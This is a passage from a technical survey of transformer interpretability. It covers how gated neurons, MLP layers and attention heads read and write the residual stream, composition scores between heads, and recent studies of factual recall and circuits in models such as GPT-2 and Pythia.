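If $g \cdot x$ is 4 and $u \cdot x$ is 2, the neuron adds 7.86$d$. If $u \cdot x$ is −2, it subtracts the same amount, so one neuron can promote or suppress whatever $d$ represents. SiLU is slightly negative for negative inputs (−0.27 at $g \cdot x = -1$), so the neuron's output there is weak and has the opposite sign to $u \cdot x$. Flipping the signs of both $u$ and $d$ leaves the neuron's output unchanged, so an analyst can't tell from $d$ alone which tokens the neuron promotes.

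Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared what neurons read with what they write in 12 models. In an enrichment neuron, $u$ and $d$ point in similar directions (a cosine above 0.5), so the neuron strengthens something already in the stream. A depletion neuron weakens what is there because the two vectors point in opposite directions. In many neurons, $g$ is unrelated to both and acts as a condition for the change. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote along a direction they read, and the share reached half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons were conditional enrichment neurons. Two random vectors in that model's stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so chance can't explain the similarity between what these neurons read and write.

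In all 12 models, the median cosine between $u$ and $d$ was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. Earlier work on GPT-2, whose neurons have no gate, found depletion neurons mostly in the early layers, so the order seems to depend on the design. Gerstner and Schütze looked only at weights and have not yet tested by ablation what these neurons do.

They also found neurons in which $g$ and $u$ are nearly perpendicular but detect the same feature. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron that reads both responds strongly and positively only when both coordinates are positive, so it is more selective than a neuron that reads one direction twice. An analyst who inspected only one input vector would overestimate the range of inputs that activate the neuron.

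### Following paths into a neuron and out of it

In a one-layer model, a neuron reads the token embedding plus whatever the heads have written, much as the unembedding does in a model without MLP layers. Path expansion therefore works up to the nonlinear function. With the normalisation scale fixed and biases left out, the inputs to the neurons at position $i$ are

$$z_i = W_{in} W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_{in} W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j.$$

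Each neuron has one row in $W_{in} W_E$, which lists how strongly each possible current token excites or inhibits it. Its row in $W_{in} W^h_{OV} W_E$ lists the same for tokens that head $h$ attends to. Elhage and colleagues compare these separate weights for each head to those in an image network, where a neuron has separate weights for each relative position in the picture.

In any model, the path from the last MLP layer's neurons to the logits is also linear if the final normalisation scale is held fixed. Column $n$ of $W_U W_{out}$ then gives the change in each logit per unit of neuron $n$'s activation.

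In deeper models, a neuron's input can still be split into contributions from earlier parts of the model. A neuron in layer 5 of GPT-2 small reads a sum of 79 vectors, the 67 that enter the layer plus the outputs of that layer's 12 heads. Neurons in earlier layers connect to it through virtual weights. But no single matrix describes the path from a token through one neuron to another, because the first neuron applies a nonlinear function.

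### Two neurons and one head

In the earlier example, the head that supported "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also had to support "keep … in bay". Two neurons can remove this error.

Let one coordinate of the stream be 1 if the current token is "in" and another be 1 if it is "at". A third is empty until the head writes there, at twice the weight it gives to "keep". With the same weights as before, 0.6 at "in" and 0.5 at "at", the head writes 1.2 and 1.0. The neurons compute

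$$\text{mind neuron} = \text{ReLU}(x_{in} + x_{keep} - 1.5), \qquad \text{bay neuron} = \text{ReLU}(x_{at} + x_{keep} - 1.5),$$

and each unit of activation adds 4 to the logit of the neuron's word.

| Current token | Head writes | Input to mind neuron | Input to bay neuron | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in", after "keep" | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 2.8 | 0 |
| "at", after "keep" | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
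| "in", no "keep" | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The "mind" neuron does nothing at "in" unless the head has moved information about "keep" there. If the unembedding doesn't read the third coordinate, the head has no direct effect on the logits.

In the top row, the mind neuron's input is the sum of 1 from "in", 1.2 from "keep" and −1.5 from the bias. Its contribution of 2.8 to the logit cannot be divided as clearly. Removing either "keep" or "in" lowers the logit by 2.8, so the two effects add up to twice the total. An analyst could instead treat the ReLU as fixed in its active state, just as attention patterns are treated as fixed. The contribution then splits into 4 from "in", 4.8 from "keep" and −6 from the bias, which add up to 2.8. But with the ReLU fixed, removing "keep" would lower the logit to −2, when it actually falls only to 0.

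A gated neuron can combine the two conditions without a threshold. If $g$ reads $x_{in}$ and $u$ reads $x_{keep}$, the activation at "in" after "keep" is SiLU(1) × 1.2, or 0.88. If either condition fails, the activation is exactly 0.

Methods that trace credit back through a model need a rule for passing it through each neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes SiLU(z) as z times a factor between 0 and 1 and freezes that factor, together with the attention patterns and normalisation scales. It also halves the credit that passes through the product in a gated neuron, because otherwise $g$ and $u$ would each get full credit for it. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) divides a neuron's credit among earlier parts of the model in proportion to what each contributed to the neuron's input. On the name task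 in GPT-2 small, this method ranked the correct name as the most important token in 97% of prompts. However, the paper tests six variants of the rule, and the model's mathematics doesn't determine which is correct, so researchers still have to confirm the results with interventions.

### Neurons as key–value memories

A year before the framework appeared, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020) proposed treating a neuron's input vector as a key that matches certain texts and its output vector as the value that the layer retrieves when the key matches. This resembles attention with neurons in place of source positions, except that the neurons' activations don't have to sum to one.

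"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" sampled ten random neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. Graduate students read the 25 pieces of text that most activated each neuron and found at least one repeated pattern for every neuron. In the lower nine layers, most patterns were superficial, such as texts ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, more of them concerned meaning, such as texts about television shows.

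Geva and colleagues interpreted the values, which are the neurons' output vectors, by multiplying them by the unembedding. In the upper layers, the top token for up to 3.5% of neurons was the word that came next in the text that most activated the neuron. The rate was close to zero in the lower ten layers, and chance would give 0.0004%.

A few neurons pair a pattern with the word that follows it, but most don't. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, and the 25 strongest examples reveal little about what a neuron does when it is only weakly active. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, so the layer's output is usually a mixture of hundreds of values. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it.

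### How a model recalls a fact

To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model has to combine the subject with the relation and then supply a word that isn't in the text. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this in the 48-layer GPT-2 and in GPT-J. They describe three steps:

1. Early MLP layers add many facts about the subject to the stream at its last token.
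2. Attention carries the relation to the final position.
3. Heads in later layers attend from the final position to the subject and extract the fact that fits the relation.

To study the enrichment step, researchers projected the vector at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary and measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share reached nearly half. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position reduced it by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. Zeroing ten layers at once may do unrelated damage, but the comparison with attention suggests that MLP layers matter more here.

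A layer counted as extracting a fact if its output at the final position had the model's eventual answer as its top token. At least one attention layer did this for 68.2% of the facts in GPT-2, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. On average, the answer ranked only about 1,000th in the vector at the subject, so the heads did more than copy a word that already stood out. In 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, some head's OV matrix already linked the subject to the answer. Heads therefore store some facts themselves, which blurs the division between MLP layers that store facts and heads that move them.

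Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that Pythia-2.8B recalls facts by adding up several partial answers. Some heads read the subject and promote facts about it whatever the question is, so they promote "basketball" even when the question is about Michael Jordan's country. Others read the relation and promote many countries at once. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers also promote many words that fit the relation. Suppose a subject head adds 1 to the logits for "Italy" and "Rome", and a relation head adds 1 to the logits for "Italy" and "Spain". Together they raise "Italy" by 2 and the other two words by only 1, although neither head singles out "Italy". An analyst who measures only the difference between the "Italy" and "Spain" logits would miss the relation head, because it raises both equally.

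The role of early MLP layers may also vary between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, corrupted the subject's embedding and restored the output of one layer at a time. Restoring early MLP layers helped most in GPT and LLaMA models, while restoring early attention layers helped most in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

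The evidence for Qwen is less consistent. When Choe and colleagues cut off the same attention layers in a second test, little changed. They concluded that this test didn't suppress attention strongly enough. A third test, which set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, again pointed to attention. They attribute the difference between families to architecture, but Qwen and LLaMA have very similar designs, so differences in training seem just as plausible.

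A transformer can select the right fact with an MLP layer or with attention heads alone. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs one model in which attention is uniform and an MLP layer selects the fact, and another with no MLP layer, in which each relation has its own head. An analyst therefore has to run experiments on a given model to find out which parts select the fact. According to *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), recent studies have also isolated relation-specific information in individual neurons, mostly in MLP layers.

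### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neuron activations can't be rotated freely as the residual stream can, so Elhage and colleagues expected features to line up with neurons. But they struggled to work out what most neurons responded to. The exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

A suspected reason that some neurons respond to unrelated texts is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons represent three features. Feature A activates only the left neuron, B only the right one, and C both. The texts that most strongly activate the left neuron will then be a mixture of A and C, which may be unrelated. A later layer can still detect A by subtracting the right neuron's activation from the left's, which gives 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C.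 But if A and B occur together, the result is also 0, just as it is for C, so the scheme works well only if A and B rarely coincide.

One remedy is to train models with a different activation function, such as Anthropic's softmax linear unit, which multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax weight within the layer. Inputs of 3, 1 and 1 become 2.36, 0.11 and 0.11, so a feature that relies on one neuron keeps most of its strength, while a feature spread evenly over many becomes very weak. The 2023 notes by Elhage and colleagues describe a number of seemingly interpretable neurons in a model designed to reduce superposition. Developers did not generally adopt the idea, and gated neurons remain the default in deployed models, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out.

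### MLP layers that an analyst can multiply out

Removing SiLU from a gated neuron leaves $(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)\,d$, which is a product of two linear functions. A layer of such neurons is a bilinear MLP. Its output along any direction $r$ is

$$r \cdot \text{MLP}(x) = x^T Q\, x, \qquad Q = \sum_n (r \cdot d_n)\; g_n u_n^T.$$

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, analyse $Q$ through its eigenvectors. Both sides of $Q$ multiply the same $x$, so they can replace it with the average of $Q$ and its transpose. This makes $Q$ symmetric, and the output becomes a sum of separate squares:

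$$x^T Q\, x = \sum_k \lambda_k\, (v_k \cdot x)^2.$$

The analyst can compute this from the weights alone, without running any text through the model.

A bilinear neuron that multiplies $x_{in}$ by $x_{keep}$ has eigenvalues of ½ and −½, and its output is

$$x_{in}\,x_{keep} = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_{in}+x_{keep})^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_{in}-x_{keep})^2.$$

If only "in" is present, both squares are 1 and cancel. With values of 1 and 1.2, the difference between the squares is 1.21 − 0.01 = 1.20. One large positive and one large negative eigenvalue therefore suggest that the layer detects when two things are present together.

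Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a six-layer model trained on simple stories. One output feature becomes active after words like "not" and promotes positive words like "good" when the context would otherwise favour negative ones. Its two largest eigenvalues in magnitude were 0.62 and −0.66. Features for negation and negative sentiment interacted strongly with each other, but each had little effect alone. An approximation using only the top two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation. They chose this example for its clarity, but when they counted only texts where the feature was active, two eigenvectors also gave correlations above 0.75 for most output features in the three language models they tested.

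The method needs a meaningful output direction to start from. In deep models, Pearce and colleagues got these directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to represent activations with a few active features. The analysis therefore still depended on data. The eigenvectors also have to be perpendicular, but the model's own features may not be.

Removing SiLU left the loss equal for the same training time and marginally worse for the same amount of data. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) makes attention polynomial as well, and reports that such transformers perform comparably to standard ones on language tasks. The main obstacle is that these methods don't apply to existing models. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* notes that a layer with a nonlinear activation has no equivalent of $Q$, so developers would have to train a bilinear model from scratch.

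### Replacing neurons or keeping them

In existing models, many researchers replace the neurons with learned features. A transcoder is a wider MLP that learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input with only a few features active at a time. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) treats transcoders as a special case of splitting weights into parts that each read one direction and write another, as a neuron does. Replacing neurons is useful only if the features are better than the neurons, and two recent studies question how much better they are.

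*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons and learned features on the same tests. Simple classifiers trained to detect concepts such as sentiment in Gemma-2-2B reached an accuracy of 0.85 with a transcoder or a sparse autoencoder and 0.83 with the neurons. However, a transformer with random weights scored 0.80, so this test hardly distinguishes good features from bad ones.

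Most transcoder features had no similar neuron in the original layer. Ye and colleagues suggest that transcoders may produce features that the model doesn't use. Superposition would also produce this result, because a feature spread over many neurons wouldn't resemble any one of them.

Arora and colleagues instead compared how many neurons or sparse autoencoder features it takes to control a behaviour. They tested subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They replaced every neuron outside a chosen set with its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained, then did the reverse, replacing only the chosen neurons. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, preserved almost the whole preference, and replacing them with their averages removed almost all of it. The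 model has about 459,000 neurons at each position. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons.

Earlier comparisons favoured learned features partly because they treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as its neurons. Those are coordinates of the residual stream, and circuits built from them were about 100 times as large as circuits built from the activations before $W_{out}$.

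A small set of neurons may still be hard to interpret, because each of the 200 could respond to several unrelated things in other texts. The test also used fixed sentence patterns and left the attention heads intact. But Li and Subramani found that circuits made of neurons were more specific to a task than circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers, so single neurons are a reasonable place to start before training a replacement.

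## Measuring from the weights which parts read each other's output

In the hand-worked induction circuit, the previous-token head writes to slot two and the induction head reads its keys from that slot, so the connection is obvious. Trained models have no such slots. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and in each pair the earlier head can feed the later one through Q-, K- or V-composition. An analyst can rank all these possible connections without running the model by using Elhage and colleagues' composition score.

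### The composition score

Let $W$ be the matrix with which the earlier part writes to the residual stream and $R$ the matrix with which the later part reads from it. The score is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm, marked $F$, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator measures the size of the virtual weights between the two parts, and the denominator keeps the score from rising just because one part has large weights. Wang extended the score from heads to neurons:

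| Connection | $R$ (later part) | $W$ (earlier part) |
|---|---|---|
| K-composition | $W_{QK}$ | $W_{OV}$ |
| Q-composition | $W_{QK}^T$ | $W_{OV}$ |
| V-composition | $W_{OV}$ | $W_{OV}$ |
| Head to neuron | input vector, as a row | $W_{OV}$ |
| Neuron to head | any of the three head matrices | output vector |
| Neuron to neuron | input vector, as a row | output vector |

For two neurons, the score is the absolute cosine between the two vectors. K-composition uses W_QK instead of W_K because a key direction that no query matches has no effect on attention.

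In the hand-worked example, the W_OV of L0H0 has four entries of 1, so its norm is 2. The W_QK of L1H0 has four entries of 5, so its norm is 10. Their product also has four entries of 5, which gives

$$C_K = \frac{10}{10 \times 2} = 0.5.$$

The scores for Q- and V-composition are 0, because L1H0 builds its queries and values from slot one, where L0H0 writes nothing.

A score of 0.5 may seem low for two heads that fit together perfectly. The reason is clearer when the squared score is written as a weighted average:

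$$C^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k\, q_l \cos^2\theta_{kl}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of $R$'s squared size in its $k$-th reading direction, $q_l$ is the same for $W$'s $l$-th writing direction, and $\theta_{kl}$ is the angle between them. Both heads in the example use four directions equally, so every $p$ and $q$ is 1/4. Each writing direction matches only one reading direction, so $C^2$ is 4 × 1/16 = 1/4 and $C$ is 1/2. Two heads in GPT-2 small that matched in all 64 directions, with equal strength in each, would score 0.125. A score of 1 is possible only if each part uses a single direction.

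The score therefore means little without a chance level. If an analyst rotates one part's directions at random, each $\cos^2\theta_{kl}$ averages 1/d_model. The weights $p_k q_l$ sum to one, so $C^2$ also averages exactly 1/d_model. The root-mean-square chance level is 1/√12 = 0.29 in the example and 0.036 in GPT-2 small. Wang also gives the exact variance, with $d$ for d_model:

$$\text{Var}(C^2) = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 - \tfrac{1}{d}\Big)\Big(\sum_l q_l^2 - \tfrac{1}{d}\Big).$$

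In the example, this makes the standard deviation of $C^2$ about 0.019. The K-composition score is 8.8 standard deviations above chance, and the other two are 4.4 below chance. A score of 0 therefore means that the later head reads less of the earlier head's output than a random head would.

### The two-layer result and its correction

Elhage and colleagues computed all three scores for the heads of a two-layer attention-only model and subtracted the average for random matrices of the same shapes. Most pairs of heads scored well below that average. The published diagram showed only K-composition from one layer-0 head, which attends mainly to the previous token. The layer-1 heads that read from it were the induction heads.

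The score measures the size of a connection but not what it does. If the 5s in the W_QK of L1H0 were −5s, the head would avoid the token it should copy, and the score would still be 0.5. Elhage and colleagues therefore also looked at eigenvalues. In all the induction heads, both the K-composition term and the OV table had strongly positive eigenvalues, as expected if the heads match identical tokens and copy what they attend to. This was further evidence for the mechanism, beyond the large scores.

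The diagram itself was wrong because of the software bug mentioned earlier. For K-composition, with $g$ for the earlier head, the library should have computed the norm of

$$W_Q^T W_K\, W_O^g W_V^g,$$

but it moved $W_Q^T$ to the right-hand end or $W_V^g$ to the left-hand end, which can change the norm. The wrong version gives a high result only if the later head's queries also read from the directions that the earlier head copies from. Induction heads meet this extra condition, because the query describes the current token and the key describes a copied one. In the hand-worked example, both versions give 0.5. If L1H0 built its queries from slot three instead, the correct score would still be 0.5, but the wrong one would be 0.

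The bug therefore made induction stand out and hid other connections, mainly the one from the head that attends to the last several tokens.

A safe shortcut first turns the squared norm into a trace, which does allow factors to move from one end to the other:

$$\lVert W_{QK}W_{OV}^g\rVert_F^2 = \text{tr}\left(X^T\, (W_Q W_Q^T)\, X\, (W_V^g W_V^{gT})\right), \qquad X = W_K W_O^g.$$

In GPT-2 small, $X$ and the two matrices in brackets are only 64 × 64. Using shortcuts like this, Wang scored all 633 million eligible pairs of the model's parts in 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

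### Virtual attention heads

When two heads connect through V-composition, their combined effect has the same form as that of a single head:

$$(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}) \otimes (W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}).$$

This virtual attention head has its own attention pattern and its own OV matrix. Suppose each of the two heads puts 0.8 of its attention on the previous token and 0.2 on the current one. The virtual head then puts 0.64 on the token two back, 0.32 on the previous token and 0.04 on the current one. More abstract patterns can also combine. A head that finds the previous clause and another that finds the subject of a clause could together find the subject of the previous clause.

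Elhage and colleagues found no significant V-composition in their two-layer model. But a model with 12 heads per layer has 144 virtual heads across two layers, and many weak ones could add up to a large effect. Ordinary ablation can't remove them, because a virtual head's output never appears separately in the model's activations. Elhage and colleagues instead ran the model several times:

1. Run the model normally and save all the attention patterns.
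2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. The loss now depends only on the direct path from embedding to unembedding.
3. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. The loss now depends on the direct path and on paths through one head.
4. Repeat step 3. Each repetition lets in paths through one more head.

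The drop in loss from one run to the next is the marginal effect of the newly added paths. A two-layer model is complete again after only one repetition. The paths through two heads had a fairly small effect, and Elhage and colleagues concluded that single heads in the second layer deserved the most attention.

Because the saved patterns stay fixed, every run keeps the effects of Q- and K-composition on where heads attend, so the result doesn't measure how much those two matter. The order of the runs also favours short paths, since any improvement that either a short or a long path could provide is attributed to the short one. Elhage and colleagues speculate that virtual heads matter more in larger models, where their number grows much faster than the number of ordinary heads.

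### All pairs of heads in seven models

Wang computed the scores for seven models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, after folding layer normalisation into the weights. The table shows the percentage of head pairs that were at least two standard deviations above or below chance:

| Model | K: above / below | Q: above / below | V: above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
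| GPT-2 medium | 54 / 28 | 62 / 20 | 25 / 58 |
| GPT-2 large | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40 / 39 | 48 / 33 | 24 / 57 |
| Pythia-160M | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

Averaged over the three kinds of composition, 70–89% of each model's head pairs were far from chance. In untrained models, only 2–3% of pairs fell beyond two standard deviations on either side. V-composition was mostly below chance in every model. This agrees with how little of it Elhage and colleagues found, but Wang has no explanation for it. The Pythia models' Q- and K-composition scores strictly apply only when the distance between query and key positions is zero, because these models use RoPE and the formula uses plain $W_Q^T W_K$.

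Above-chance reading between heads develops earlier in training than below-chance reading. After 1,000 training steps, 61% of Pythia-160M's head pairs were already above chance for K-composition and almost none were below. By the end of training, 27% were below.

The typical pair of neurons is no closer than chance, but there are far more close pairs than expected by chance. Among the 623 million neuron pairs in GPT-2 small, chance would produce about 14 with an absolute cosine above 0.2. Wang found 140,927, of which 2,066 were above 0.5. On ordinary text, the activations of the pairs above 0.5 had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs, so the neurons in these pairs tend to be active together.

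So many head pairs are far from chance that being above chance doesn't make a connection special. Wang therefore compared each pair with others of the same composition type and the same distance in layers, which left 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections in GPT-2 small. For all five of the model's main induction heads, the strongest K-composition came from the previous-token head L4H11, which Wang's method found without any information about induction.

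### Narrow channels between heads

The score works less well for some other known connections. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, studied the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between "Mary" and "John". Heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random heads.

They solved this by splitting the earlier head's W_OV into its 64 channels, each of which reads one direction and writes another, and scoring each channel separately. A rough calculation shows why this helps. If both heads use 64 directions equally, a perfect match between one direction the earlier head writes and one the later head reads adds 1/4,096 to $C^2$. That is less than a fifth of the chance level of 1/768, so ordinary differences between pairs of heads can easily hide it. Scored alone, the same channel has a $C^2$ of 1/64, or 12 times the chance level.

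In the name circuit, four heads use Q-composition to steer the name mover L9H9 away from the repeated name. One channel stood out in each of these heads. L8H6's top channel, for example, scored five standard deviations above the average of its channels. L3H0, which detects repeated tokens, used two channels to pass information to the four heads through V-composition.

No single channel stood out in the K-composition from L4H11 to the induction head L5H5. That makes sense if a previous-token head has to copy the identity of any token, which takes many dimensions, while the steering heads mainly have to indicate which of two names to avoid. The lack of a dominant channel could also explain why the ordinary score works well for induction, since a connection spread over many channels shows up in the whole matrix.

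Merullo and colleagues tested the channels by editing the weights. They measured L9H9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Removing the best-matching channel from one steering head generally lowered this difference by 7–14%, although removing it from L7H3 had little effect. When they kept only the best-matching channel in each of the four heads, the difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept only the channel with the largest singular value in each head, it fell to 0.04, so singular value was a poor guide to which channel mattered.

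They also replaced L8H10's output with a multiple of its channel's writing direction. Depending on the sign, L9H9's attention shifted away from the first or the second name, whatever the names were, so the channel carries a name's position rather than the name itself. In a task with longer lists, three such channels together could direct L9H9's attention to a chosen item. Setting them according to the correct item's position raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64% to 86%. The researchers had to supply that position, so the result shows what the channels control but isn't a practical fix. With around nine or ten items, the regions of channel settings that selected each item became small and fragmented, which may help explain why the model struggles with long lists.

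### Ignoring the strength of each direction

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, have a different objection to the composition score. A few directions with large singular values can dominate it, and it can change substantially when an analyst prepares the weights differently. They compare only the subspaces. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span what one head writes and what another reads, their measure is

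$$\text{PK} = \lVert U^T U'\rVert_F^2.$$

If the subspaces share exactly $k$ directions and are otherwise perpendicular, PK is $k$. In the hand-worked example, L0H0's output and L1H0's keys share all four directions, so PK is 4, the maximum. The value expected by chance is 16/12, or about 1.33. For two heads in GPT-2 small, the maximum is 64 and the value expected by chance is about 5.3.

PK and the composition score can differ widely. Suppose a head writes along direction a with strength 10 and along b with strength 1, and a later head reads b and c equally. The composition score is only 0.07, because nearly all of the first head's strength is along a, which the later head doesn't read. PK is 1 out of a possible 2. The composition score understates the connection if the first head's inputs on real text mostly make it write along b, and PK overstates it if they rarely do.

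Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 9,504 head pairs in GPT-2 small by each measure and checked how well the top pairs picked out 36 heads with known roles in the name task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, PK scored 0.395 on average and the composition score 0.265. Since those 36 are a quarter of the model's heads, a random ranking would probably score about 0.25. PK also scored higher in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B (0.251 against 0.190). But for V-composition in GPT-2 small, three other similarity measures scored higher than PK.

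A measure scores well on the test by finding heads from one well-studied circuit, whether or not the two heads in a pair exchange information. PK also missed some connections known to matter in that circuit. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that the composition score might do better on other circuits.

### A community of 30 heads

Wang also tested whether the selected connections identify groups of heads that work together. A standard clustering algorithm divided most of GPT-2 small's heads into five communities. One community had 30 heads, including all five main induction heads, L4H11, and two of the three name movers.

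Wang then ablated heads by replacing each one's mixed values with their average, and measured copying as the drop in loss when a random sequence appears a second time. Ablating the whole community removed 94.7% of this drop, compared with 60.8% for the five induction heads alone. Ablating random groups of heads matched by layer typically removed about 2–3%.

The heads in the community partly substitute for each other. Ablating L4H11 alone removed 1.9% of the gain, and ablating the remaining 24 heads removed 13.5%, but ablating all 25 together removed 72.9%. Other heads can apparently do L4H11's job when it is missing, so an analyst who ablated only L4H11 would conclude that it hardly matters. This substitution doesn't fit well with Rushing and Nanda's tentative remark that previous-token heads don't seem to be repaired.

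The result was equally clear in GPT-2 medium, where a community of 47 heads accounted for 93.4% of copying and the five main induction heads for only 4.7%. It was weaker elsewhere:

- In GPT-2 large, the community contained a quarter of all heads, and ablating it raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats.
- In GPT-Neo, random groups from the same layers removed 97% of copying.
- In Pythia-2.8B, the community had 443 of the 1,024 heads. A layer-matched control had to include half of them and removed 90.5%, although a control made only of other heads removed 2.9%.

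Neuron scores are also somewhat useful. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by how strongly the five induction heads read them. Ablating the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, reduced copying by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for matched random neurons. Ablating only the top 100 reduced it by less than 1%.

### Deleting two dimensions

The two-dimensional subspace mentioned earlier also comes from these scores. Wang added up each residual stream direction's squared scores with all the head, embedding and unembedding matrices, and took the ten directions with the highest totals. Wang then chose the two of these that carried the most information about position relative to tokens. For the Pythia models, which have no position vectors, Wang made this choice using activations on random text, so it didn't depend on weights alone.

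Deleting the two directions before every layer and before the unembedding removed most copying, but it also damaged ordinary prediction. The table compares this with deleting the two directions in which activations vary most:

| Model | Copying lost | Rise in ordinary-text loss (nats) | Copying lost, activation directions | Rise in loss, activation directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 1.6 | 87% | 7.0 |
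| GPT-2 medium | 83% | 3.4 | 89% | 7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 82% | 1.3 | 87% | 3.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 96% | 8.1 | 42% | 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 86% | 9.7 | 78% | 7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 90% | 8.6 | 85% | 8.2 |

Deleting random pairs of directions had almost no effect on either measure. But even the smallest rise in loss, 1.3 nats, typically cuts the probability of the correct token to about a quarter of what it was. For the Pythia models, the rise alone is close to the 10.8 nats of total loss from uniform guessing. A model that can barely predict anything will also fail to copy, so in these models the deletion is weak evidence that the two directions have a special role in induction. The evidence is better for the GPT-2 models, where deleting Wang's directions did much less general damage than deleting the activation directions, but reduced copying by a similar amount.

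### Possible connections and real traffic

Wang describes the map as one of "potential connectivity, not traffic". The previous-token head and the induction head in the hand-worked example have a K-composition score of 0.5 for any text, even one without repeated tokens, where the induction head finds no match and the connection contributes nothing useful. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that the Frobenius norm also treats all input directions as equally common. Real activations are concentrated in some directions, so a channel with a high score may read a direction that is almost never active.

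A strong connection can be hard to interpret. By the PK measure, head L4H7 in GPT-2 small reads from directions that many earlier heads write to, and writes to directions that many later heads read. But it mostly attends to the current position, where the residual stream already carries the earlier heads' outputs forward, so Yamagiwa and colleagues leave open how much the head adds.

Merullo and colleagues had a similar problem with L8H3, which has one channel with a very high score for L9H9's queries. Removing the channel changed L9H9's preference between the names by less than 0.01. On other text, L8H3 tended to attend to plausible continuations, such as "pork" after "eating". Adding the channel's output to the stream raised L9H9's attention to those tokens slightly on average, but not consistently. After several experiments, the function of the connection suggested by the weights was still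 unclear.

An analyst has to look at activations to see which channels a model uses on a given prompt. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, start with one head attending to one token. They split the attention score into the contributions of every earlier part along every singular direction of W_QK, and remove the most influential contributions one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the connections that explain why the head attended to that token. They then repeat the procedure on the heads that supplied those contributions. For models with RoPE, they rotate the token vectors instead of the matrix, so each head keeps a single W_QK.

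Most of the connections they found in the name task used only one direction, which supports the idea of narrow channels. But the channel varied with the order of the names in GPT-2 small, and with smaller changes in wording in Pythia-160M. When Franco and colleagues gave the task in four languages, many of the same parts were involved each time, but they often communicated along different directions. A score computed from the weights is the same for all these prompts, so it can't show such differences. Their method, however, traces only why heads attend where they do, not what they move through V-composition.

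## Turning the final residual state into a next-token prediction

The connections traced so far affect the output only if they change the final vector that the unembedding reads. That vector is the sum of everything written to the residual stream, so an analyst who holds the final normalization scale fixed can calculate how much each write contributes to a prediction.

### From the final vector to probabilities

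With the normalisation folded into the weights as before, the logit of token $t$ is

$$\ell_t = \frac{w_t \cdot x}{\sigma} + b_t.$$

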